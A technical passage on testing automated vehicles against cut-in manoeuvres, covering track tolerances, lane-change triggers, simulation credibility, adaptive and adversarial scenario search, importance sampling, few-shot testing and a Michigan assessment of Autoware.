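The protocol also limits timing errors to 0.1 s in tests where the vehicles' paths cross, and position errors along the path to 1.0 m in turning tests. Neither limit applies to cut-ins, so their TTC error depends mainly on the speeds.

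For small errors, the relative error in TTC is roughly the relative error in the gap minus the relative error in the closing speed. In the faster test, the planned closing speed is 50 km/h, and the tolerances allow 49 to 52 km/h. If the final gap were exactly the planned 20.8 m, TTC would lie between 1.44 and 1.53 s.

In practice, the gap changes too, because the effect of the speed errors on it grows during the lane change. Suppose the platform starts at the correct gap of 63.7 m. If the test vehicle is 1 km/h too fast and the target 1 km/h too slow, the final gap is 18.5 m and the TTC is 1.28 s. If the test vehicle is at the correct speed and the target is 1 km/h too fast, the final gap is 22.3 m and the TTC is 1.64 s. A test vehicle that waited until the end of the lane change to brake would need to brake at 5.6 m/s² in the first run and 4.2 m/s² in the second. Euro NCAP credits the cruise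 control only for braking of up to 5 m/s², with a small allowance, so two valid runs of the same case could fall on opposite sides of that limit.

The slower test is much more sensitive because an error of 1 km/h is a tenth of the target's speed and noticeably changes how long the target takes to cross the lane. With the same start gap and no braking, the final gap could be from 6.6 m to −9.7 m. A negative gap means the front of the test vehicle would already be past the target's rear. A laboratory can avoid most of this error by controlling the speeds more tightly than the protocol requires, or by continuously adjusting the target's movement to the test vehicle's position. For motorcycle targets, Euro NCAP already allows a speed error of only 0.5 km/h during the lane change, to make results from different platforms comparable.

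The cruise control adds another source of error because Euro NCAP sets the test speed on the car's own display, which can read higher than the true speed. If a car displays 120 km/h but is travelling at 117 km/h, the faster test ends with a TTC of 1.79 s, unless the laboratory corrects the trigger point.

Measurement errors are far smaller. In the faster test, the permitted errors in position and speed add up to about 0.01 s of TTC, so a laboratory can know quite precisely which case it ran, even if it differed from the planned case.

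These figures limit how fine a track grid can usefully be. In the faster test, the final gaps of valid runs can differ by 3.8 m and their closing speeds by 3 km/h. Steps of 5 m and 5 km/h keep neighbouring cases apart, but with steps of 2 m and 2 km/h, a run planned for one case could easily end up with the values of the next. For the slower test, even a 5 m step is too fine unless the laboratory controls the target more tightly. Runs that miss their planned values are still useful if testers plot them at the measured gap and closing speed.

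### When the test vehicle slows down first

Tolerances can't correct for a test vehicle that reacts before the cut-in starts. In the slower Euro NCAP test, a system that is active 10 s before it would reach the slow car in the next lane has almost 5 s to detect that car before the car moves over. A cautious system may slow down during that time, so the planned gap never occurs.

Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in simulation, in *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. They connected Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, to CarMaker, a commercial simulator that models how the vehicle moves. Apollo received the exact positions of other vehicles, so sensor errors played no part. They took a cut-in from the German drone recordings in which a car accelerated in the left lane and changed lanes 7 m ahead of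 another vehicle. When Apollo drove that second vehicle, the gap at the start of the lane change was about 36 m.

The researchers attribute the difference to Apollo detecting the other car and slowing down. The 29 m difference is almost six steps in a grid with 5 m spacing, so the run provides no evidence of how Apollo handles a 7 m cut-in. The lane change began 49 s into the simulation, so Apollo's position may also have drifted from the recorded one before then. In another run on the same platform, Apollo followed the vehicle ahead at a distance of 120 to 266 m, which suggests that its settings were unusually conservative.

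How far a run departs from the plan also depends on what triggers the lane change. Take the earlier case in which a test vehicle at 60 km/h approaches a car at 20 km/h, which starts to move over 26 m ahead. Suppose that the test vehicle begins to brake gently 3 s before the planned start, slows to 53 km/h over two seconds and then holds that speed:

| Trigger | Gap at the start | TTC at the start | Deceleration needed |
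|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if the test vehicle doesn't slow down | 26.0 m | 2.3 s | 2.4 m/s² |
| A planned time | 30.0 m | 3.3 s | 1.4 m/s² |
| Test vehicle reaches a fixed point on the track | 27.5 m | 3.0 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| Gap falls to 26 m | 26.0 m | 2.9 s | 1.6 m/s² |
| TTC falls to 2.3 s | 21.3 m | 2.3 s | 1.9 m/s² |

A time trigger is the simplest, but it gives a cautious vehicle the easiest test. Replaying a recorded path against the clock has the same effect. A position trigger partly corrects this. Triggers based on the gap or time to collision (TTC) come closest to the planned difficulty, although neither restores the original closing speed of 40 km/h.

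The platform could restore the closing speed by slowing to 13 km/h, but the cutting-in vehicle would then no longer be at its planned speed. A trigger based on the gap can also fail to start the lane change at all. If the test vehicle slows to 20 km/h while still 40 m behind, the gap never falls to 26 m. Testers should report such a run separately. It is evidence that the system drives cautiously, but counting it as a pass would credit the system with emergency braking it never had to do.

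### Sorting track cut-ins by difficulty

If a track can't reproduce exact values, testers can aim for a level of difficulty instead. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried this with its Fuzzy Safety Model, the reference driver that brakes in proportion to the danger. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran a track campaign to check whether the model could sort preventable cut-ins by difficulty as well as separate them from unpreventable ones. They found that the tests were feasible and that the model sorted the cases effectively. They think it could also help plan, run and analyse cut-in tests beyond the scope of Regulation No. 157, where a few well-chosen runs have to represent many traffic conditions.

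Such a scale could use the model's thresholds. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the model's measure of urgent danger is zero at gaps above 23.8 m and reaches its maximum at 18.6 m. A tester could call gaps above 23.8 m easy, those between the two thresholds moderate and those below 18.6 m hard. The moderate class is 5.2 m wide. If the closing speed is 2 km/h too high during a three-second lane change, the gap ends up 1.7 m too short, so a run aimed at the middle of the class stays within it.

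A scale like this would help the approval authority choose the difficult cases that the regulation requires, some of which it otherwise has to pick by judgement. But the Joint Research Centre developed the model that it tested, so a check by another laboratory would be stronger evidence. The model also assumes perfect perception, and a real system might fail an "easy" cut-in because its radar doesn't recognise the side of a car.

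### Simulating the grid and checking it on the track

That weakness may have appeared when Leggett and Calcroft compared track and simulation results for the British research organisation Thatcham Research in *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework*. They used a Toyota C-HR with radar-guided cruise control because no car with an automated lane keeping system was on sale to the public at the time. The supplier of its radar, camera and brakes built the simulated version. The test vehicle travelled at 60 km/h, and the target cut in at 20 to 50 km/h.

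Both the real and the simulated car generally avoided a collision in the easier cut-ins. In the harder ones, the simulated car generally still did so with gentle braking, but the real car often failed to brake reliably and the driver had to step in. A small timing error on the track is unlikely to explain this difference, because the platform started its lane changes at the correct distance.

Leggett and Calcroft suggest that the simulated radar detected the target under ideal conditions. On the track, the radar mostly faced the target's side, which nobody had yet certified as a realistic imitation of a car's side. The real Toyota might therefore have done better against a real car, so the track result isn't necessarily the correct one. The simulation also included only parts of the vehicle's software and left out the weather and the road surface. The platform had trouble moving sideways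 faster than 1.5 m/s, so the track tests couldn't check the quickest lane changes.

Despite the mismatch, the researchers proposed a "mega-grid", in which the manufacturer would simulate a large number of cases and an independent laboratory would repeat some of them on a track. The track results would count most toward the score. This approach uses the strengths of both methods, since a simulator can run thousands of closely spaced cases at exactly the planned values, while a track test includes the real sensors, brakes and tyres.

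Euro NCAP now uses a similar system of predictions and spot checks for frontal crash avoidance. For a car approaching a slower one in the same lane, its grid combines 11 pairs of speeds with seven positions of the target across the test vehicle's width. The manufacturer predicts the result for each cell, and Euro NCAP randomly selects five for the track. It accepts a prediction if the impact speed is within 2 km/h of the predicted band. The cruise control rating has only two car cut-ins, so the laboratory runs both.

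Random selection stops a manufacturer from making only the checked predictions accurate, but five checks can't confirm a whole grid. If one prediction in ten were wrong, five random checks would find no errors nearly 60% of the time. A laboratory would need 59 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a large grid where 5% of predictions are wrong.

Testers can learn more from each check by comparing measurements instead of only passes and failures. They should first rerun the simulation with the speeds and gap measured on the track, so that set-up differences don't look like simulator errors. They can then compare when braking began, how hard the vehicle braked and how much room was left. If the simulated and real gaps differ by up to 1 m, a simulated pass with 3 m to spare is fairly convincing, but one with 0.5 m to spare needs a track run. Thatcham's simulator gave identical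 results whenever the inputs were the same, so testers need track data to measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

Another option is to drive a real vehicle on a track among simulated traffic. *OVPD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings from a Chinese competition in which 20 teams drove this way through 15 linked scenarios, each triggered at a separate point on the route. In one scenario, a simulated car accelerated and forced its way into the test vehicle's lane. The method captures how the real vehicle's brakes and steering behave, and the simulated car can move sideways faster than a robot platform without risk of damage. But the test vehicle's own sensors can't detect a simulated car, so the method wouldn't have shown whether Thatcham's radar could recognise the target's side.

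### Evidence that a simulator is credible

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 rely more on simulation than Regulation No. 157 does. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, both require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose.

ISO/PAS 34506, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, sets out common criteria and procedures for qualifying a "virtual test environment", the complete set-up in which developers run simulated tests. ISO published it on 7 October 2026 as a publicly available specification, a type of document that can come out before a full international standard. Highways News describes three levels of assessment: how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. An approval authority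 can take the results into account, but they don't replace the requirements of Regulation No. 185.

The specification covers open-loop and closed-loop testing. In an open-loop test, recorded data go into the driving software, but its decisions don't affect what happens next. A recorded cut-in at 7 m therefore stays at 7 m. Testers can check whether the software detects the car and commands braking, but not whether the vehicle would stop in time. In a closed-loop test, each decision changes the situation that follows. That can reveal a collision, but the gap can also grow from 7 to 36 m, as it did with Apollo.

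According to ISO's summary of a late draft, the guidelines cover environments made entirely of software and may extend to tests with real electronic components or a whole vehicle. They are intended for developers, testing organisations and regulators.

The ISO specification does not cover the performance of the driving system itself or the validation of individual models, such as models of a sensor or of vehicle motion. A manufacturer that simulates cut-ins therefore still needs separate evidence that its radar model responds realistically to the side of a car, which may be where Thatcham's simulation went wrong.

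## Searching for failures and estimating crash rates

A developer wants to know where in the parameter space the test vehicle fails, but most cases in an evenly spaced grid lie far from any failure. Adaptive search helps find the failures. An authority may also want to know how often the vehicle would crash in traffic. A grid is poorly suited to estimating this because it gives a cut-in that happens every day the same weight as one that happens once in ten years. Weighted sampling helps with this estimate.

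### Adaptive search, step by step

An adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes a common version:

1. Run a small set of initial cases, spread out by a grid, a Latin hypercube or a similar design. More parameters need more initial cases.
2. Fit a *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of a case from its parameters.
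3. Score the untested cases with an *acquisition function*, a formula that combines predicted danger and uncertainty, and run the case with the best score.
4. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and repeat until a stopping rule applies.

The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every untested case. Suppose only one case has been tested, and its result differs from the expected average by y. For an untested case at distance d in the parameter space, the model uses a correlation of ρ = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the distance over which results stay similar. It predicts a difference of ρy from the average, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation before any tests. As d increases, ρ falls from 1 towards 0, so the predicted result moves from the tested result towards the average, and its standard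 deviation rises from 0 towards σ.

Suppose the search measures each result by the safety margin introduced earlier, in metres. One simple acquisition function subtracts twice the standard deviation from the predicted margin, and the search runs the case with the lowest score:

| Untested case | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 40 m, closing speed 20 km/h | 35 m | 5 m | 25 m |
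| Gap 20 m, closing speed 45 km/h | 3 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| Gap 12 m, closing speed 15 km/h | 9 m | 6 m | −3 m |

The search tests the 12 m case next, although the model predicts a comfortable pass, because so few nearby cases have been tested that a failure is still possible. Without the uncertainty term, the search would keep returning to the most dangerous area already found. In *Exploration and Cluster-Based Analysis of Simulated Logical Scenarios*, Schütt searched two logical scenarios for critical regions this way instead of simulating a grid, then used the trained surrogate to judge how certain the results were.

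A surrogate can also replace some of the simulations. *SimFusion* (2026), whose experiments include a cut-in test of the Autoware driving system, compares its own method with a search that does this. The search puts an interval around each prediction, based on the surrogate's average error in cases not used to train it. It accepts the prediction if the whole interval lies on the pass side or the fail side, and otherwise runs the full simulation. This allows for only small errors. If the interval extends one average error in each direction and the errors follow a bell curve, more than 40% of the true results fall outside it.

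### A search checked against 27,000 runs

To measure what a search misses, researchers must already know which cases are hazardous. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* established this by simulating a full grid of 30 × 30 × 30 cut-ins, or 27,000 cases. The test vehicle used the driving system built into a commercial simulator and started at 30 m/s. The other car started 30 to 110 m ahead at 20 to 30 m/s, and after three seconds it began a lane change that took two to three seconds. The researchers scored each run's risk by the space the test vehicle had left to drive in. A score of 1 meant a collision, and they counted every case above 0.8 as hazardous, so some hazardous cases were only near misses.

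The search repeatedly splits the parameter space into more and less dangerous parts. It prioritises parts that have produced high risk scores, that the surrogate predicts badly, or that contain few runs. It also prioritises parts that contain both safe and hazardous cases, because the edge of a failure region must pass through them.

From the 500th run, the researchers checked every 250 runs whether to stop the search. They divided the space into equal cells, set aside one run from each cell that had any, and trained a second surrogate on the rest. The search could stop once the runs set aside covered at least 80% of the cells and the second surrogate predicted their results with a score of at least 0.9. The prediction score passed 0.9 several times while coverage was still too low, and at those points the search had missed a good deal. The search stopped after 2,750 runs, about a tenth of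 the grid.

The researchers then used the surrogate to predict all 27,000 results. Their measure was the F2 score, which resembles the F1 score but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The search scored 0.947, and random sampling scored 0.855. The paper doesn't state recall, the share of hazardous cases identified, but since precision can't exceed 1, the score formula implies a recall of at least 93% for the search and 82% for random sampling. The paper's discussion of the stopping rule gives the search's score as 0.9 instead, which would lower its minimum recall to 88%. All these figures count hazardous cases that the surrogate predicted correctly, most of which the search never ran.

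Random sampling did fairly well here because the hazardous region was large. The researchers also tested both methods on an artificial function of four parameters in which only 0.004% of the space was hazardous. Of 30,000 random points, about one should land in a region that small, and random sampling scored 0.029, compared with 0.962 for the search. But the function rises smoothly towards its hazardous peaks, so the search could follow the slope. A search would have much less of a slope to follow with the software error imagined earlier, which delays braking only at closing speeds between 42 and 48 km/h.

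The researchers examined the two hazardous cut-ins that differed most. The other car started 31.5 m ahead at 23.5 m/s in the first and 48.7 m ahead at 20.0 m/s in the second. Both times the test vehicle began to brake only when the lane change was almost complete, and the researchers attribute the hazard to this late response. The mechanics support this explanation, because if the test vehicle had braked one second after the lane change began, a deceleration of 3.7 m/s² would have been enough in the first case and 5.6 m/s² in the second.

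However, performance model 1 in Regulation No. 157 would have crashed in both cases too. If the other car crosses a 3.5 m lane at a constant sideways speed, the model starts braking about 1.4 to 1.5 s after the lane change begins, with 3 to 5 m left. An authority using this model would call both collisions unpreventable. The search cannot distinguish preventable collisions from unpreventable ones because its risk score measures only how dangerous a run was.

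### Adversarial cut-ins and avoidable collisions

Adversarial generation changes the other car's whole path, rather than just a few parameters, to make the test vehicle fail. Without further conditions, the easiest way to do this is to cause a collision that nobody could avoid, such as by swerving into the test vehicle's front wheel. Developers can't learn what to fix from such collisions.

In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made avoidability part of the scenario description. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time, such as two vehicles staying more than 5 cm apart from a given moment until the end. Each condition names the one vehicle whose path it may change. A language model drafts the conditions from a description in words, and a program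 rejects any draft in which the test vehicle could react before the attack is visible.

The method then builds a cut-in in this order:

1. It starts from an ordinary traffic scene in which the test vehicle follows a normal path.
2. It changes the attacker's path as little as possible until the attacker cuts in dangerously close to a test vehicle that doesn't react.
3. It fixes the attacker's path and finds the moment when the attack becomes visible.
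4. It adds a reaction delay, which is 0.6 s in the paper's braking example, and from then on looks for a response that avoids every collision. If it finds none, the scenario fails the check.

The order matters because an attacker that has access to the response will adjust its path to follow it. When the researchers calculated both paths together, the attacker's path led to a collision with a non-reacting test vehicle in 41% of cut-in attempts, although the specification required only an unsafe gap. When they calculated the paths in order, this happened in at most 1% of attempts.

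In 400 attempts, half of them cut-ins and half braking by the vehicle ahead, the method produced 284 valid scenarios. The response in step 4 is calculated using the attacker's future movements, which a real vehicle would not have. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the check with a vehicle that simply brakes in its lane after the reaction delay. It avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios and never needed to brake harder than 2.0 m/s².

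That makes the scenarios fair but also rather easy, as Regulation No. 157 counts a risk as imminent only from 5 m/s². The researchers then made the cut-ins harder by having the attacker brake to a standstill after entering the lane, so that the test vehicle needed more than 4 m/s² to stop behind it. This worked in 62 of 100 cases. They ran two planners, neural networks that choose a vehicle's path, on those 62 cases and on their easier versions:

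| Planner | Failures in the easier cut-ins | Failures in the harder cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Flow Planner | 9% | 58% |
| Diffusion Planner | 2% | 15% |

All the failures in the harder cut-ins were collisions with the braking attacker in which the planner was at fault. Developers can act on that result, but it depends on what counts as a fair reaction time, because 0.6 s is about half the 1.15 s that performance model 1 takes to react after detecting a lane change. The planners received the other vehicles' positions directly, so the tests did not cover perception.

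### Why a pass rate is not a crash rate

The researchers designed these cut-ins to be dangerous, so a planner that fails 58% of them would crash in a smaller share of the cut-ins it met on the road. The pass rate on an ordinary grid doesn't measure crash risk on the road either, because it depends on which cases the tester includes. A vehicle that fails only at gaps of 5 and 10 m fails 17% of the cases in a grid of gaps from 5 to 60 m with a 5 m step, but only 8% if the tester extends the grid to 120 m.

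A crash rate needs the exposure distribution, which gives the probability p(x) that a cut-in in traffic has the parameter values x. The chance of a crash in a random cut-in is then the exposure-weighted sum

P(crash) = Σ P(crash | x) × p(x)

over all possible cases x. P(crash | x) is the chance that the vehicle crashes in case x, and in a simulation that always gives the same result it is either 0 or 1.

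For a small example, suppose there are only four kinds of cut-in:

| Kind of cut-in | Share in traffic | Does the vehicle crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap opening | 90% | No |
| Gap closing slowly | 9.9% | No |
| Short gap, closing fast | 0.09% | No |
| Very short gap, closing fast | 0.01% | Yes |

A grid with one case of each kind gives a pass rate of 75%, while the weighted sum gives a crash rate of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 cut-ins. Even this would be a poor result, because if the vehicle met a cut-in about every 20 km, as the Dutch test car did, it would have a cut-in collision about every 200,000 km. That is over four times as often as US drivers have a reported crash of any kind.

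The most direct way to estimate the sum is to draw cut-ins at random as they occur in traffic, run them and count the crashes. If the true rate is p, the estimate from n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.96 times that. To keep the margin below a fraction β of p itself, the tester needs

n = (1.96/β)² × (1 − p)/p

runs. With p = 1/10,000 and β = 10%, n is about 3.8 million. These runs would contain about 384 crashes, and the precision depends almost entirely on that number. A vehicle that crashes in only one cut-in in a million would need a hundred times as many runs for the same precision.

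A thousand simulators that each take a minute per run could finish 3.8 million runs in under three days. The same runs would take 44 years on a test track operating around the clock at ten runs an hour.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let q(x) be the probability with which the tester draws case x. Multiplying and dividing each term of the weighted sum by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

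P(crash) = Σ [P(crash | x) × p(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of the bracketed quantity when cases come from q instead of p. The tester can therefore draw n cases from q, weight each crash by p(x)/q(x), and divide the sum of the weights by n. The estimate is right on average as long as q(x) is above zero wherever the vehicle can crash.

In the example with four kinds of cut-in, a tester might choose these probabilities:

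| Kind of cut-in | p | q | Weight p/q | Expected number in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap opening | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 |
| Gap closing slowly | 9.9% | 20% | 0.495 | 2 |
| Short gap, closing fast | 0.09% | 30% | 0.003 | 3 |
| Very short gap, closing fast | 0.01% | 40% | 0.00025 | 4 |

If the ten runs turn out as expected, the vehicle crashes four times. The estimated crash rate is 4 × 0.00025/10 = 0.0001, which is correct. With three crashes, the estimate would be 0.000075. For a margin of 10%, the tester needs 576 runs instead of 3.8 million, because 40% of the runs now end in a crash and every crash has the same weight.

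The ideal q would be proportional to P(crash | x) × p(x). Every run would end in a crash with the same weight, so a single run would give the exact crash rate. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing where the vehicle crashes and how often, so testers use a surrogate's crash probability in place of the real vehicle's. The number of runs they save depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the vehicle.

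### From accelerated evaluation to a scenario library

Zhao and colleagues brought importance sampling to this problem in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2017). In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, Feng and colleagues objected that a suitable sampling distribution q becomes exponentially harder to calibrate as the number of parameters grows. They instead proposed building a library of critical cases once and using it for many vehicles.

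For the cut-in, Feng and colleagues divided the range into steps of 2 m and the range rate into steps of 0.4 m/s, which gives 3,420 cases. They took the exposure of each case from 414,770 cut-ins that cars with sensors recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan. For the surrogate, they fitted a standard car-following model to human driving and limited its braking to 4 m/s².

They defined the criticality of a case as the surrogate's crash probability multiplied by the exposure. Of two cut-ins in which the surrogate always crashes, the more common one therefore ranks higher. They ran an optimiser from 50 starting points to find critical cases, then extended the search to neighbouring cases until the criticality fell below a threshold. The finished library held 184 cases, or 5.4% of the total.

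To test a vehicle, they drew 95% of the runs from the library in proportion to criticality, and the other 5% evenly from the remaining cases. The test vehicle was the same simulated car that Zhao and colleagues had used, with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. This method took 51 runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while random draws from traffic took 96,300, almost 1,900 times as many.

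Random sampling is a weak baseline for this comparison. With two parameters and a simulation that always gives the same result, a tester could run all 3,420 cases once, multiply each result by its exposure and add up the products with no sampling error. The library reduces the number of runs by a factor of 67 compared with that approach, which matters a good deal on a test track but very little in simulation. The advantage is clearer with more parameters. Thirty seconds of car-following took 33 parameters, too many for a full grid, and an extended version of the method needed 50 runs, compared with 18.75 million for random sampling.

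### Few-shot testing

An authority may be able to carry out only ten track runs, so even 51 may be too many. With so few runs, an importance sampling estimate depends heavily on which cases happen to be drawn. Few-shot testing avoids this by selecting a fixed set of cases, each with a fixed weight, instead of drawing them at random.

In *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, each selected case represents all the possible cut-ins that are more similar to it than to any other selected case. Its weight is their combined share of the cut-ins that occur in traffic. If one of ten cases represents 0.3% of cut-ins and the vehicle crashes only in that one, the estimated crash rate is 0.3%. An optimiser adjusts the ten cases to minimise the largest error in this estimate across a set of surrogate vehicles. It places most of them near the edge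 of the surrogates' failure regions, where the surrogates disagree, and leaves only a few to represent the huge number of harmless cut-ins.

The first version measured resemblance simply as distance in the parameter space. In *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, a neural network learns it from the surrogates' results instead. The researchers tested this version on three simulated vehicles, repeating each test 1,000 times from different starting points. The average error, as a share of the true crash rate, was:

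| True crashes per 1,000 cut-ins | Random draws from traffic, 10 runs | Even spread, 10 runs | Few-shot, 5 runs | Few-shot, 10 runs | Few-shot, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 194% | 97% | 24% | 20% | 13% |
| 1.42 | 197% | 100% | 42% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.66 | 199% | 116% | 35% | 31% | 23% |

Random draws give such poor estimates because ten runs can only produce rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. For the first vehicle, 97% of ten-run tests contain no crash and give a rate of zero, and nearly all the others give a rate over 30 times too high.

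Some few-shot estimates had larger errors than average. With ten runs, 1% of repetitions had errors above 36% for the first vehicle and above 59% for the second. The estimates are accurate enough to tell a vehicle with three crashes per 1,000 cut-ins from one with 0.7, but not to rank two similar vehicles.

The method also guarantees that the error will stay within a limit calculated beforehand, provided the test vehicle's results are a blend of the four surrogates' results. The researchers checked this with 1,000 such blends, and the largest error was 32% of the true rate for the safest vehicle. A real vehicle's results may not be such a blend. All four surrogates and all three tested vehicles were versions of one car-following model with different settings, so they share a pattern of crashing when the gap is short and closing fast. A vehicle whose camera misses certain cars would not follow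 that pattern, and the ten cases would probably not reveal the fault. A fixed set of cases, like a published grid, also makes it easier for developers to tune a vehicle to the test.

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) adapts the surrogates, and *X4Val* (2026) learns them from driving data. *X4Val* also uses *control variates*, which are easily computed measurements that correct an estimate based on a few slower ones. In one of its case studies, a full simulation measures how far a planner strays from the recorded path after three seconds. The easier measurement compares the planned path with the recording and needs no simulation. Suppose the planned path is off by an average of 1.0 m over all recordings but 1.2 m over the few chosen for simulation. Those few must be harder than average, so the tester lowers the estimate from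 the simulations.

Every run adds information because every run has some distance from the recorded path. A crash rate is harder to estimate this way because that distance, though easy to measure, has to predict the rare runs that end in a crash.

### How the estimate can go wrong

Both importance sampling and few-shot testing depend on choices made before the first run, and a poor choice can produce a precise-looking wrong answer.

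The first danger is a poor sampling distribution. Suppose the vehicle in the four-part example also crashes in the third kind of cut-in, so that its true crash rate is 1 in 1,000. The tester's surrogate handles that kind well, so the tester gives it only 0.1% of the runs. There is a 56% chance that none of the 576 runs includes it. The tester then reports a crash rate of about 1 in 10,000 with a margin of 10%, which is ten times too low. If one run does include it, that crash has a weight of 0.9 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 600. The method is still right on average over many repetitions, but the tester has the result of only one.

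The scenario library has the same weakness. Suppose a vehicle crashed in one case that makes up 0.1% of all cut-ins but lies outside the library. Fewer than one in a thousand sets of 51 runs would include that case. If a set did include it, the case's weight of about 65 would push the estimated crash probability above 100%.

Testers can cap the weights by drawing a fixed share of the runs from the traffic distribution itself. With a share of 5%, no weight can exceed 20, because q(x) is never less than 5% of p(x). They can also check the weights after the test. If one or two crashes account for most of the total, the testers need more runs, even if the calculated margin is small.

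Adding runs does not correct an error in the exposure distribution. If the tester assumes that very short, fast-closing gaps make up 0.01% of cut-ins but the true share is 0.03%, the vehicle in the original example crashes three times as often as the tester calculates, even from a billion runs.

De Gelder and Op den Camp's fitted distribution, described earlier, may have contained too many extreme cut-ins. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found the opposite error, too few extreme actions, in a model of how drivers accelerate and brake. The researchers started simulations from recorded traffic and drew each vehicle's acceleration from a predicted distribution at every step. Using a bell curve produced significantly fewer crashes than the real-world baseline, while using a distribution that allows more extreme actions produced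 a crash rate that did not differ significantly from the baseline.

One remedy is to adjust the traffic model until its crashes match official statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) does this by changing how often simulated drivers make each kind of error. The adjustment assumes that doubling an error's frequency doubles the crashes it causes.

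Importance sampling makes it easy to check how much the estimated crash rate depends on the exposure distribution. The runs depend only on q, so a tester can replace p with a second plausible distribution and recalculate the weights without repeating any runs. If the two crash rates differ by a factor of three, a sampling margin of 10% reflects only a small part of the real uncertainty.

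## What passing a fixed set of cases does not show

A vehicle can pass every case in a fixed test and still have a very high crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, which Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in October 2026, reports both results for Autoware Universe. This open-source system had no collisions in 108 cut-in runs, but it failed eight of the assessment's 14 tests, and in simulated town traffic it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as human drivers.

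### How the Michigan test chose its cut-ins

The researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public set of traffic recordings, and described each by the gap and the closing speed at the moment the other car starts to move sideways. In the test, that car holds its speed and follows a sine-shaped path. The test vehicle's normal speed on the simulated road was 30 km/h, so the closing speed could not be higher than that. The researchers graded each combination of gap and closing speed by the deceleration needed to avoid a collision:

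| Risk level | Deceleration needed | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 0.27 m/s² | No |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | Yes |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | Yes |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | Yes, with the closest spacing |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 m/s² | No |

The first three boundaries come from recordings of human drivers, in which 80% of decelerations exceeded 0.27 m/s², 10% exceeded 1.96 m/s² and 1% exceeded 4.41 m/s². The last boundary is the limit of tyre grip on a dry road.

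The researchers chose 36 cases to reach a "95% confidence level". The methodology paper, Part I, assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and gives each case a neighbourhood that is smaller if the case is harder. The confidence after n passed cases is

Conf(n) = 1 − ∫ p(c) q(c) dc

where p(c) is the chance of a hidden failure at the point c, and q(c) gives more weight to points with large neighbourhoods. The integral covers only the neighbourhoods of the tested cases, and p(c) rests on an assumption about how failures spread, not on measurements of the vehicle. The 95% is therefore mainly a rule for spacing the cases. If the 108 runs were independent random draws from one population of cut-ins, they would rule out only failure rates above 2.7% with 95% confidence.

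The runs were also much easier than planned. At least 43 belonged to high-risk cases, which should have required braking of at least 4.41 m/s², but only one run did. All the others required less than 2.2 m/s², except two in which the vehicles already overlapped at the start. The starting gap was under 2 m in 82 runs, so the closing speed in nearly all of those must have been below about 10 km/h.

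Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Autoware may have slowed before the lane change began, as Apollo did in the simulation described earlier. In 98 runs it was braking from the moment the other car started to move sideways.

Autoware braked at an average of 1.7 to 2.1 m/s² in every cut-in run, regardless of how much the situation required. Only one run required hard braking, at 4.9 m/s². Autoware averaged about 2.0 m/s² in that run and still avoided a collision, perhaps because it braked harder at first. In the roundabout-merging runs that ended in a collision, it averaged only 2.6 to 3.0 m/s² when the situation required 3.4 to 4.1 m/s². The cut-in result is good evidence that Autoware handles very close cut-ins at low closing speeds, but little evidence of how it handles those that require hard braking.

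### What the crash rate adds

To estimate the crash rate, the researchers had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with six signalised intersections, three roundabouts and a 300 m stretch of main road. They used importance sampling to make other drivers behave dangerously more often. They estimated one crash every 332 miles, compared with one every 333,000 miles for drivers in Michigan.

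This does not show that the cut-in test missed a weakness in handling cut-ins. Liu and colleagues sort the crashes into head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions, and chart each type's share without giving the numbers. A cut-in crash would usually count as a sideswipe or rear-end collision, but so would many other crashes. The three faults they describe in detail concern a roundabout where Autoware got stuck, drivers who failed to give way, and a wrong prediction that a car would run a red light.

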